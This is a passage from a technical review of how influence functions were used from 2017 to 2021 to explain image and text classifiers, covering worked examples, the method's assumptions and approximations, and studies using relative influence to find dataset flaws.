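# Early uses of influence functions to explain neural network predictions, 2017–2021

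## What an influence score measures and what it assumes

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that had the largest effect on a regression, usually in tiny datasets. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg, for example, used 24 observations and 10 parameters. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to modern machine learning, including neural networks. Over roughly the next four years, researchers used them to explain individual predictions by image and text classifiers. Each explanation is a ranked list of training examples that supported or worked against the prediction.

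In 2017 most explanation methods took the trained model as given and looked for the parts of the input that affected its prediction. The best-known result was the saliency map, a picture of the input with the important parts highlighted. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes one for images by treating the network as approximately linear. In a linear model, a pixel's importance is the size of its weight. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear model approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The same method gives each word in a text a score.

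Koh and Liang wanted to know where a model came from, so they asked how a prediction would differ if a given training example had been missing. A saliency map can't answer this. It may highlight one word in a misclassified film review, but it doesn't show how the classifier learned to treat that word as a sign of a negative review. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) argued that saliency maps for text may show which inputs were important to a model, but not why.

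### From retraining to a formula

The loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. Training adjusts the model's parameters, of which a deep network has millions, to reduce the average loss over the training set. The gradient of the loss on an example lists, for every parameter, how fast that loss would rise if the parameter increased slightly. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Moving away from the trained parameters in a sharply curved direction raises the average loss more than moving the same distance in a flat one.

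The direct way to answer Koh and Liang's question is leave-one-out retraining: delete one training example, train again, and measure how the loss on the test example has changed. With 10,000 training examples that means 10,000 training runs. The influence score is a shortcut that needs only the model already trained:

influence score of training example i = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_test and g_i are the loss gradients at the test example and the training example, and H is the Hessian. The gradient g_i gives the direction in which the training example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian converts that push into a parameter change, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying by g_test then gives the resulting change in test loss.

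Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so deleting an example means changing its weight by −1/n. The formula starts from the rate at which the test loss responds to a very small change in that weight. Multiplying this rate by −1/n gives the predicted change in test loss after deletion, which equals the influence score divided by n. A positive score therefore marks a helpful example, whose removal should raise the test loss, and a negative score marks a harmful one. Koh and Liang's quantity has the opposite sign because they reported the effect of adding weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) still includes a footnote explaining this difference.

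Comparing papers also requires checking which label each one used to compute the test gradient. Han and colleagues used the label the model predicted, even when it was wrong, because they wanted to know why the model had made that prediction. When the model is wrong, a "helpful" example in their sense is one that supported the mistake.

### Four numbers and their mean

The smallest useful example is a model with one parameter, an estimate of the mean. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from the estimate. Training gives an estimate of 4. The gradient of the loss at each value is then 4 minus that value, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 5, the gradient is −1 and the loss is 0.5.

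| Training value | Gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in test loss on removal | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −3 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.28 |
| 10 | −6 | +6 | +1.50 | +4.00 |

The signs and the ranking are right, though a little surprising. Of the four training values, 3 is nearest to the test value, yet it is harmful because it lowers the estimate from the 4.33 that the other three would give. The only helpful example is the outlier, 10. An influence score measures an example's effect on the model, which may have little to do with how closely the example resembles the test case. The outlier also has by far the largest score, a pattern that recurred in real datasets and led to normalized versions such as relative influence.

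The size of the forecast is nearly right for 3, but almost three times too small for 10. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two approximations behind such errors. The formula treats the shift in the parameters as proportional to the change in weight, so it predicts that the estimate will fall by 1.5 when 10 is removed, but the estimate falls by 2. The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line, along which a fall of 2 would raise the loss by 2. Because the loss is a curve, it actually rises by 4.

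Both errors shrink with the size of the step. If the training set held 1,000 copies of each value, removing a single 10 would have a predicted effect of 0.0015, within about 0.1 per cent of the true effect. Removing all 1,000 copies would bring back the original error, because their scores add up to 1.5 while the loss still rises by 4. The formula therefore suits the deletion of one ordinary example from a large dataset, but it is much less trustworthy for a whole group or for a single example that dominates the fit.

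### What the formula takes for granted

The mean example meets all the conditions under which Koh and Liang derived their score. Training must have reached the minimum of the average loss, where the overall gradient is zero and drops out of the derivation. That loss must be twice differentiable so that it has a Hessian. It must also be strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which makes the Hessian invertible and guarantees that "the model trained without this example" refers to a single model.

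Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all of these assumptions, but deep networks usually violate every one. Their loss surfaces have many low points and saddles, engineers often stop training early, and the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, has no derivative at zero. Nine years after Koh and Liang, Sindlinger and colleagues list a true minimum and a positive-definite Hessian as assumptions that neural networks usually violate.

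Koh and Liang recognized these problems and proposed fixes. Where the loss has kinks, they replaced it with a close, smooth approximation, but only for calculating influence. For early stopping, they showed that near a minimum the predicted parameter change is off by roughly the same constant for every training example, so examples can still be compared. For a Hessian with negative or zero curvature, they added damping, a small constant on the diagonal.

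Damping changes influence scores a good deal. In a direction with curvature 1, damping of 0.01 shrinks the estimated parameter change by one per cent. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001, it shrinks the change by a factor of 11. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping amounts to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so a damped score approximates retraining that is kept close to them. The usual amount of damping is not always enough to make the curvature positive in every direction. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, used regularization of around 0.0001 on an image network whose most negative curvature was about −5.

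The influence formula can be justified without assuming convexity. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if the Hessian is invertible and the model is at a stationary point (one where the gradient is zero), then a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, which the formula approximates. But retraining may not reach that point. This is the main reason why agreement with retraining, which Koh and Liang found to be good on a small network, became the most disputed claim about the method.

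### Making it affordable

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. A million-parameter network's Hessian would have a trillion, which is too many to invert the matrix.

Influence scores can be computed without ever writing down the Hessian. A method Pearlmutter published in 1994 multiplies the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector, using about as much computation as a gradient. These products are enough to approximate H⁻¹ g_test, which has to be done only once per test example. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with that vector.

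Koh and Liang tried two ways of multiplying g_test by the inverse Hessian. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative solver, passes through the entire training set at each iteration. LiSSA, a random estimator they adapted from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan's *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), was faster. Its first estimate is the vector v = g_test. At each step, it draws a training example at random, subtracts that example's Hessian times the current estimate from the estimate, and adds v. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. The estimates can diverge if the curvature is too large, so users first scale the loss down. On 55,000 digit images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten repeats of 5,000 steps, fewer draws than there were images.

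The other way to reduce computation was to train, and therefore differentiate, only part of the network. In one set of experiments, Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. This left logistic regression on the frozen layers' features, which takes less computation and restores convexity. Han and colleagues froze the first 8 of the 12 layers of BERT, a widely used language model, and trained the last 4 and the output layer. This also takes less computation than using the full model, but the problem is still not convex. In both cases, the scores cover only the examples used to train the upper layers, so they omit the influence of the earlier data that trained the frozen layers.

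Even so, Han and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on one GPU, a consumer RTX 2080 Ti, to score 10,000 training examples for one test input. At that rate, explaining 50 predictions would take about eight hours. They drew one of their training sets from a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs, and scoring the full collection for one prediction would take over six hours if the time grew in proportion. They set the damping at 0.003 so that LiSSA would converge in a reasonable time, which means that limits on computing time partly determined what the scores measured.

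LiSSA still requires a lot of computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that it often needs thousands of iterations, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. Newer work mostly replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation. K-FAC, for example, approximates the curvature of each layer using two much smaller matrices. In a controlled classification task, Hong (2025) found in *Better Hessians Matter* that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better scores, which was not guaranteed for models that violate the formula's assumptions. Storing or recomputing the training gradients also remains a bottleneck when explaining many predictions over a large dataset, according to *LoRIF* (2026).

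### Faithful or merely convincing

If the computation returns five training examples, they can be judged by two different standards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made that forecast.

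Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish it either. Their example is a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would reflect its reasoning.

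Saliency maps that do similarly well on one standard can easily differ on the other. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven kinds of map on a classifier for breast MRI scans. Most of the maps tied to a specific diagnosis picked out the lesion in malignant cases, but they differed substantially in how much the model's confidence fell when the researchers hid the highlighted regions. The ranking of the two best methods even depended on how the researchers hid a region, for instance by painting it black or white. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

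Han and colleagues called influence functions "in a sense inherently 'faithful'" because they trace a prediction to the examples most responsible for it. Jacovi and Goldberg would consider this claim unproven, and the broken assumptions support their caution. Influence functions have an advantage over most explanations because researchers can check them by removing an example, retraining the model, and seeing whether the loss changes as forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest that faithfulness comes in degrees, which fits the results of such a check better than a yes or no, as the forecasts for 3 and 10 show.

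Plausibility is much easier to test, since it only requires looking at the retrieved examples. But in the mean example, someone judging by resemblance would pick 3 as the training value that best supports a prediction for 5 and discard 10 as an obvious error. According to the influence scores, 10 supports the prediction and 3 hurts it, and retraining confirms this.

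## The first demonstrations: a fish photograph and a hospital readmission model

Koh and Liang tested influence scores as explanations in two case studies. In one, they asked why two very different classifiers recognized the same photograph of a fish. In the other, they deliberately damaged a hospital dataset and checked whether the scores could be used to find the damage.

### One fish, two classifiers

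Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was Inception v3 with every layer except the top one frozen. The other was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which classifies an image by comparing its pixels with those of stored training images and gives closer matches more weight. They then picked a test photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of the training images on it under each model.

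The SVM's results were close to what its design would predict. Training images far from the test photograph in pixel values had almost no influence, and among the nearer ones, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Fish and dogs could each be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive look of a clownfish, while the SVM matched images superficially.

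A dog that helps a model recognize a fish looks like a mistake, but the formula allows for it. With only its top layer in training, Inception is a logistic regression, and the influence score splits into four factors:

score = (y_test × y_i) × (1 − p_test) × (1 − p_i) × x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x_i

Here y is +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and x is the list of features that the frozen layers compute for an image. The two middle factors are never negative, so the sign depends on whether the labels match and on the last factor, which is a similarity between the two images, adjusted by the inverse Hessian. If that similarity is negative, training on the dog image helps the model classify the fish image correctly.

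Suppose there are only two features, orange patches and stripes, which usually occur together in the training images. Let the Hessian have 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. The test fish is very orange with faint stripes (1, 0.2), and one training dog has bold stripes and little orange (0.2, 1). The dot product of their feature vectors is 0.4, so without the Hessian the dog would count as harmful. With the inverse Hessian the similarity is −1.2, which makes the dog helpful. Training on the dog lowers the weight on stripes. Most of the fish have both features, so the weight on orange has to rise to keep them correctly classified, which helps the model classify the orange test fish.

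Koh and Liang found the reverse of this effect in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 7 would help a test 7 and every 1 would harm it. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s. Inception's top-layer features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are also never negative, so the inverse Hessian must also be what made some dog images helpful.

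This explains how a dog image could help, but it doesn't confirm that these particular ones did. Koh and Liang checked the formula against retraining on models of handwritten digits, not on the dog and fish classifiers. Someone who sees a dog ranked as supporting "fish" can't tell from the ranking whether features really compensate for each other or the score is wrong. The clownfish interpretation is based on two images for one test photograph, so the evidence shows only that it is plausible.

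The scores also omit the effect of the data used to train the frozen layers, which may include some of the same 1,800 images. Koh and Liang took the frozen weights from a copy of Inception v3 in the Keras software library that had been pretrained on ImageNet.

### Four children in 20,000 patients

The hospital study used records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. Each record had 127 features, including age, length of stay and test results. A logistic regression predicted whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang chose this setting because hospitals serve different populations, and a model trained on one population can do poorly on another, a problem called domain mismatch.

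The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which raised the readmission rate among children in the training data from 1 in 8 to 3 in 4. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set.

Koh and Liang picked one of those misclassified children at random and scored the training patients by their influence. The 4 children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned to hospital had a large positive score, and the other 3 had large negative scores.

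The signs differ because the model wrongly predicted that the test child would be readmitted. The one training child who was not readmitted supported the correct answer, and the other three supported the wrong one. Using the predicted label instead, as Han and colleagues did, would have flipped all four signs, and the three readmitted children would have appeared to support the prediction.

The formula also accounts for the size of the gap. The children share a yes/no feature that is zero for everyone else, so only these 4 patients can push directly on its weight. The loss is also very flat in that direction, since each patient with a given yes/no feature adds at most 0.25 to the total curvature along that feature's weight. For 4 children in 20,000 patients, the average curvature is at most 0.00005. For a feature that half the patients share, it can reach 0.125, or 2,500 times as much. Any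 penalty on large weights adds the same amount to both and reduces this ratio, but a push in such a flat direction still moves the parameters a long way.

For comparison, Koh and Liang also examined the model's coefficients, a common practice, but the one for the child indicator didn't stand out because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. A coefficient shows how much a feature changes the forecast for patients who have it, but not how many patients the estimate is based on, so one learned from 4 children can look the same as one learned from 4,000 adults.

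Influence scores did better than reading the model's coefficients, but that is a weak baseline. Counting the patients in each age group would have revealed that the training set had only 4 children, and sorting the test errors by age would have shown where the model was failing. These checks might have worked as well as influence scores, but Koh and Liang tried neither. They also did not test whether a search for the patients most similar to the misclassified child would have returned the same 4 children.

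### Changing a training example instead of deleting it

Identifying the 4 children didn't show which of their features mattered, so Koh and Liang used a second quantity, the influence of perturbing a training input. It estimates how the test loss would change if a training example were slightly altered rather than removed.

Changing an example amounts to deleting the old version and adding the new one. The predicted change in test loss is therefore the old version's influence score minus the new version's, divided by n. In the earlier example, where a model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the value 10 has a score of +6 and a 9 in its place would have a score of +5. The formula therefore predicts that changing 10 to 9 will raise the test loss by (6 − 5)/4 = 0.25. The actual rise is 0.28.

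For very small changes, the difference becomes a derivative, with one number for each input feature. The result works like a saliency map for a training example, highlighting the parts that affect the prediction through training. Koh and Liang computed it for the 4 children and found that the child indicator contributed significantly to the size of the children's scores, but they gave no figure. A derivative is a slightly odd tool for a yes/no feature, which can't change by a small amount. Subtracting the scores of the two versions avoids this problem because it works for changes of any size.

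The better evidence for the derivative comes from an attack on the dog and fish classifier. Koh and Liang used the derivative to choose pixel changes to a training image that would raise the loss on a particular test image. The changes were too small to see. They then retrained the top layer and repeated the process up to 100 times. Of 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, they flipped 335 (57 per cent) by altering one of the 1,800 training images for each. With 10 altered images per test image, they flipped all but one. Because they retrained after each step, the attack shows that the derivative can identify changes that alter the model. But an attack can succeed even if the derivative doesn't rank every feature correctly, as an explanation must.

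### Linear models and a planted flaw

Every model in these case studies is linear on fixed features. The readmission model and the frozen Inception network are both logistic regressions, and the SVM is a linear classifier in the feature space that its kernel defines. The derivation of the influence formula therefore largely applies to them, except that the SVM's loss has a kink, which Koh and Liang handled with a smooth approximation.

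When all of a network's layers are trained, removing a training example can change the features the network learns. Neither case study tests whether influence scores can explain the predictions of such a network.

The hospital study was also much easier than real debugging. Koh and Liang had planted the flaw, so they knew that it involved children and chose a misclassified child as their test case. An engineer would usually start with a mix of errors and not know which feature linked them. Still, the 4 children had so much more influence on the prediction than the other patients that an engineer who happened to pick a misclassified child would probably have noticed the pattern.

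Influence scores can rank only the patients in the training set, but the errors arose because 20 children were missing from it. The engineer would still have to infer that cause from the children who remained. The scores of individual patients also do not determine what a whole group contributes, and Koh and Liang left the effect of a subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital, as an open question.

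### Later searches for flaws

Researchers have since repeated the test with planted errors on other models and used similar scores to find errors that nobody had planted. In the unplanted cases below, the training and test data came from the same source. These cases therefore show that the scores can help find a model's weak spots, but not that they can reveal an unknown mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used.

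Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, reused the hospital data with an ensemble of decision trees. Because trees have no smooth parameters to differentiate, the method keeps each tree's structure fixed and recalculates only the values at its leaves. This time the flaw was planted among patients in their forties, by filtering the data to cut the number readmitted in that group from 169 to 17. The overall readmission rate fell only from 10.7 to 10.0 per cent. They then averaged the influence of four groups of training patients on test patients in their forties. In the table, a positive number means the group helped.

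| Training patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| In their forties | +0.384 | −0.146 |
| Other ages | −0.124 | −0.137 |

The few remaining readmitted patients in their forties were clearly the most helpful, which correctly suggests that the training set needed more of them. The scores for harmful patients are much less informative. Patients in their forties who were not readmitted scored −0.146, hardly different from the −0.137 for those of other ages. Sharchilev and colleagues also grouped the patients by the feature they had tampered with, so the table confirms an answer they already knew.

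With deep networks, the choice of test example matters a great deal. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) adds a misleading background to an image dataset. For 50 test images with that background, it reports that 91 per cent of the top 1 per cent of training images, ranked by influence, had it too. The paper still calls for much more testing before anyone relies on the method.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the user doesn't know about the model's flaw. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class, in tasks that included reading X-rays of hands and knees. When a test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. With clean test images, the rankings gave no such warning,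 because the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class did not differ detectably between flawed and sound models. In a study with 200 participants, those who saw influence rankings gave the flawed and the sound model the same median rating, 3 out of 5.

Labelled errors from the new setting can help a user who doesn't know the signal in advance. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test examples whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways, find the groups with low accuracy, and retrieve the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on them. They added a tag, stripe or blur to every training X-ray from the mid-puberty class and left the test X-rays clean. The worst group consisted of mid-puberty test images, and about 80 per cent of the most harmful training images carried the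 added signal. The method needs test data that already contain the error, and Wang and colleagues note that the user must still work out which feature caused it.

Wang and colleagues also searched for errors they had not planted. On ImageNet, a network with about 69 per cent accuracy had 25 weak groups, containing 954 images with a combined accuracy of 34.9 per cent. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The most harmful images for this group all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. The result is striking because few people would think to check those two classes together. But Wang and colleagues took the harmful images from the test set and treated them as training data. They justified this shortcut by saying that there is no distribution shift between ImageNet's training and test images, which also means that the example can't show whether the method can detect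 such a shift.

Some of their other groups are less surprising. In a news classifier, one group held 45 business stories that the model had labelled as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. The method tends to group examples that share the same mistake, because the gradient behind each score depends on the true label and the predicted probabilities. A table of true against predicted labels would also show that the model labelled business stories as world news, but it would not link them to particular training examples.

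Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, went on to remove the training images that their scores marked as harmful and retrain the model. Accuracy rose on the group of images where it had been lowest, which is stronger evidence than a convincing list of images. The scores come from TRAK, a related method that replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from compressed gradients and averages the results over many trained models. For the ImageNet class of tench, a freshwater fish, the scores separated photographs with people in them from photographs without, and for cauliflower they separated yellow from white. Other researchers had already reported the same biases, though, and the images used to find them came from ImageNet's own training set.

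A more direct way to look for a mismatch is to compare the two datasets. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) describes training a classifier to tell two datasets apart, then using influence scores to find the examples that contribute most to the distinction. The user doesn't have to choose a misclassified patient first, but does need a sample from the place where the model will be used.

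Influence functions still have trouble finding flaws in medical images, which are close to the setting that motivated the hospital study, even when the flaws are planted. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the labels in two datasets and examined the 10 most harmful training images for a misclassified test image in each. All 10 had flipped labels in the dataset of handwritten digits, but only 3 did in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The paper describes the CheXpert result as better than chance, but 10 images drawn at random would include 3 or more with flipped labels about one time in three.

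## Why raw scores return outliers, and the normalized scores proposed instead

In the hospital study, it was useful that the four children had by far the largest influence scores. More often, this tendency to pick out unusual examples makes explanations less useful. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed that the training examples with the highest scores are often mislabelled or unusual, and that the same few examples come up for many different test inputs. Someone who asks about several images of handwritten digits may get the same badly written training digit as the explanation each time. To correct this, they divided each score by a measure of how much the training example changes the whole model.

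### A factor that grows with the training loss

One of the four factors in the logistic-regression score is 1 − p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to the training example's label. The loss on the example is −log p_i, so the factor rises with the loss. The factor is 0.01 for a training image whose label the model gives probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a mislabelled copy of that image, so the copy has 99 times as much influence. Koh and Liang noted that this factor lets outliers dominate the model's parameters.

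The inverse Hessian can add to the effect, as it did for the four children, because an odd example is more likely to have features that few other examples share.

Both terms are nevertheless needed for accuracy. Using their logistic regression model for telling 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang picked a test image of a 7 and recomputed the training images' scores with one or both terms removed. Without the factor 1 − p_i, many images whose full score was close to zero received large scores. The model already fits these images well, so deleting one would barely change the model. Without the inverse Hessian, many harmful 7s were scored as helpful. With both terms removed, the score was little more than the pixel overlap between the training and test images, which tracked the full score poorly.

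Koh and Liang compared these variants with the full score, not with retraining. But they had also checked the full score against retraining on a logistic regression for all ten digits, and the two matched closely. An accurate estimate of the effect of removing an example will therefore favour mislabelled and odd examples, because removing them changes the model most.

### Length and direction

Any influence score is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

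score = ‖g_test‖ × ‖H⁻¹g_i‖ × cos(g_test, H⁻¹g_i)

Double bars denote a vector's length. The vector H⁻¹g_i describes how the training example moves the model's parameters. The cosine compares its direction with that of the test gradient, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of H⁻¹g_i doesn't depend on the test input, so a training example with a very long vector tends to have a score of large magnitude for every test input.

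A model with two parameters illustrates the result. Its Hessian is the identity matrix, which drops out of the score, and the two test gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model fits training examples a and c well, and their gradients are short, while b is an outlier.

| Training example | Gradient | Length | Raw score, test (1, 0) | Raw score, test (0, 1) | Score ÷ length, test (1, 0) | Score ÷ length, test (0, 1) |
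|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| b | (2, 5) | 5.39 | 2 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| c | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The outlier b has the highest raw score for both test inputs, even (1, 0), with which it is poorly aligned. After division by length, a scores highest for one test input and c for the other. Normalizing removes the advantage of length, but it doesn't exclude outliers. b is still a close second for (0, 1) because it points in nearly the same direction.

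Barshan and colleagues illustrated the same thing with a linear classifier of points on a plane. Under raw influence, a single outlier was the most influential example for every test point in a large region, and one of five other high-loss examples was the most influential everywhere else. Under their normalized score, the outlier's region shrank, and the most influential example elsewhere was one of 65 others.

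### Two versions of relative influence

Leave-one-out retraining changes each training example's weight by the same amount, 1/n. Barshan and colleagues let the amount vary. They limited how much the model could change, then asked which training example would move the test loss most if its weight changed as far as that limit allowed.

In θ-relative influence, the budget limits how far the parameters move. Changing the weight of example i by ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g_i and changes the test loss by −ε times the influence score. If the parameters may move a distance of at most δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹g_i‖, and the largest possible change in test loss is

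δ × |score| / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖

The budget δ is the same for all training examples, so it drops out of the ranking:

θ-relative influence = score / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖

In the two-parameter model, a budget of 0.1 allows the weight of example a to change by 0.32 but the weight of the outlier b by only 0.019.

In ℓ-relative influence, the budget limits how much the model's losses change. Reweighting example i by ε changes the loss on any example z by −ε g_zᵀH⁻¹g_i. Barshan and colleagues limit the average square of this change, taken over inputs from the training set with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Multiplied out, the average is

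ε² × g_iᵀ H⁻¹ M H⁻¹ g_i

where M is the average of g_z g_zᵀ. For a model trained to maximize the probability of its labels, M is the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. (Strictly, the derivation puts the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian throughout, and Barshan and colleagues found that the two retrieved similar examples in practice.) M then cancels one of the inverse Hessians and leaves ε² × g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i, which is ε² times the self-influence, the example's score on its own loss. The largest allowed ε is therefore δ divided by the square root of the self-influence:

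ℓ-relative influence = score / √(self-influence)

The two versions differ where the loss is flat. A large parameter change in a flat direction counts heavily toward the θ limit but only slightly toward the ℓ limit. The two versions are the same when the Hessian is the identity matrix. Barshan and colleagues found that both retrieved similar-looking images, and used the θ version for most of their examples.

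In two-class logistic regression, either division cancels the factor 1 − p_i, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the loss on a training example no longer affects the size of its score. A correctly labelled image that the model is sure about and a copy with the wrong label get relative influence of equal size and opposite sign. Relative influence therefore ranks higher the same well-fitted images that became overrated when Koh and Liang removed the loss factor.

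Normalizing also takes more computation, because the denominator requires a product with the inverse Hessian for every training example, while raw scores require only one per test input. Barshan and colleagues computed the denominators in advance, using K-FAC-based approximations to the Hessian.

### Evidence for relative influence

Barshan and colleagues first measured how often the same training examples were retrieved for different test images. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network (24,234 parameters, 73 per cent accuracy) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each model, they retrieved the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images, then counted the distinct examples and measured the probability the model assigned to their labels.

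| Model | Score | Distinct examples in the 10,000 lists | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | Raw influence | 4,984 | 0.27 |
| Digits, logistic regression | θ-relative | 29,317 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, network | Raw influence | 4,869 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, network | θ-relative | 26,381 | 0.91 |

The first and third rows confirm the complaint about raw scores. Fewer than 5,000 different images filled the lists' 50,000 places, and the model fitted many of those images badly. The improvement in the other rows is weaker evidence, because dividing by a quantity that grows with the loss necessarily favors examples with a lower loss. Random selection would also give low overlap. Picking five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random for each test input would yield about 31,600 distinct images, more than relative influence did. The counts show that the normalization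 does what its formula implies, but not that the retrieved images had anything to do with the predictions.

A retraining experiment comes closer to answering that question. For each of 100 random test digits, Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image under each method, deleted it, and retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed.

| Method for choosing the deleted image | Rise in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
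|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes in loss over the training set. Deleting the image chosen by θ-relative influence had about 80 per cent as much effect on the test digit as deleting the one chosen by raw influence, and moved the parameters a tenth as far. The standard errors on the test loss are 0.0023 for raw influence and 0.0027 for the θ version, so the difference in effect may be noise. This result is the best evidence for the method because it indicates that an example can be specific to a prediction and still have nearly as much real influence on it.

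The evidence for relative influence is limited. The method is designed to find the training examples that change the test loss most per unit of change in the model. The θ version averaged 0.459 on that ratio and raw influence averaged 0.311, but the gap is smaller than the standard errors, which were about 0.2. The experiment also used a convex model, for which the influence formula works well. Barshan and colleagues did not retrain the CIFAR-10 network, so they did not confirm that the retrieved images affected its predictions.

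For the network, the evidence consists of selected cases. The clearest uses a small recurrent network that reads a surname letter by letter and predicts its language. It was trained on 20,000 surnames in 18 languages and reached 71 per cent accuracy. The model correctly classified the test name "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most helpful training names by raw influence were Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa, all labelled Russian, which the model misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence instead returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov.

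The raw list plausibly shows which names affected training most. A Russian name that the model mistakes for Japanese has a large gradient, which pushes the model towards answering "Russian" more often. That helps nearly every Russian test name, so the list explains little about Vasyukov in particular. The second list suggests that the model recognizes the ending "-kov". However, a search for names with that ending would have produced a similar list without any model, and nobody tested the effect of deleting either set of names. The scores also covered only the network's last layer.

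For a photograph of a red truck that the network had mistaken for a car, relative influence returned several red cars of similar shape. The network called another image a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. Barshan and colleagues retrieved examples supporting each label and judged by eye that "plane" fitted better. A person could use such lists to overrule a doubtful prediction, but the evidence here is a single image.

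They also tested whether relative influence just finds the nearest neighbours in pixel distance. On the digits, 26 to 35 per cent of the images it retrieved were also among the nearest neighbours, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 per cent for raw influence. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 2.6 to 5.6 per cent, compared with roughly 1 per cent. Normalizing therefore shifts the results towards images that simply look similar, by a lot for the simple model used on the digits and only slightly for the network used on CIFAR-10.

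### Leaving out the Hessian

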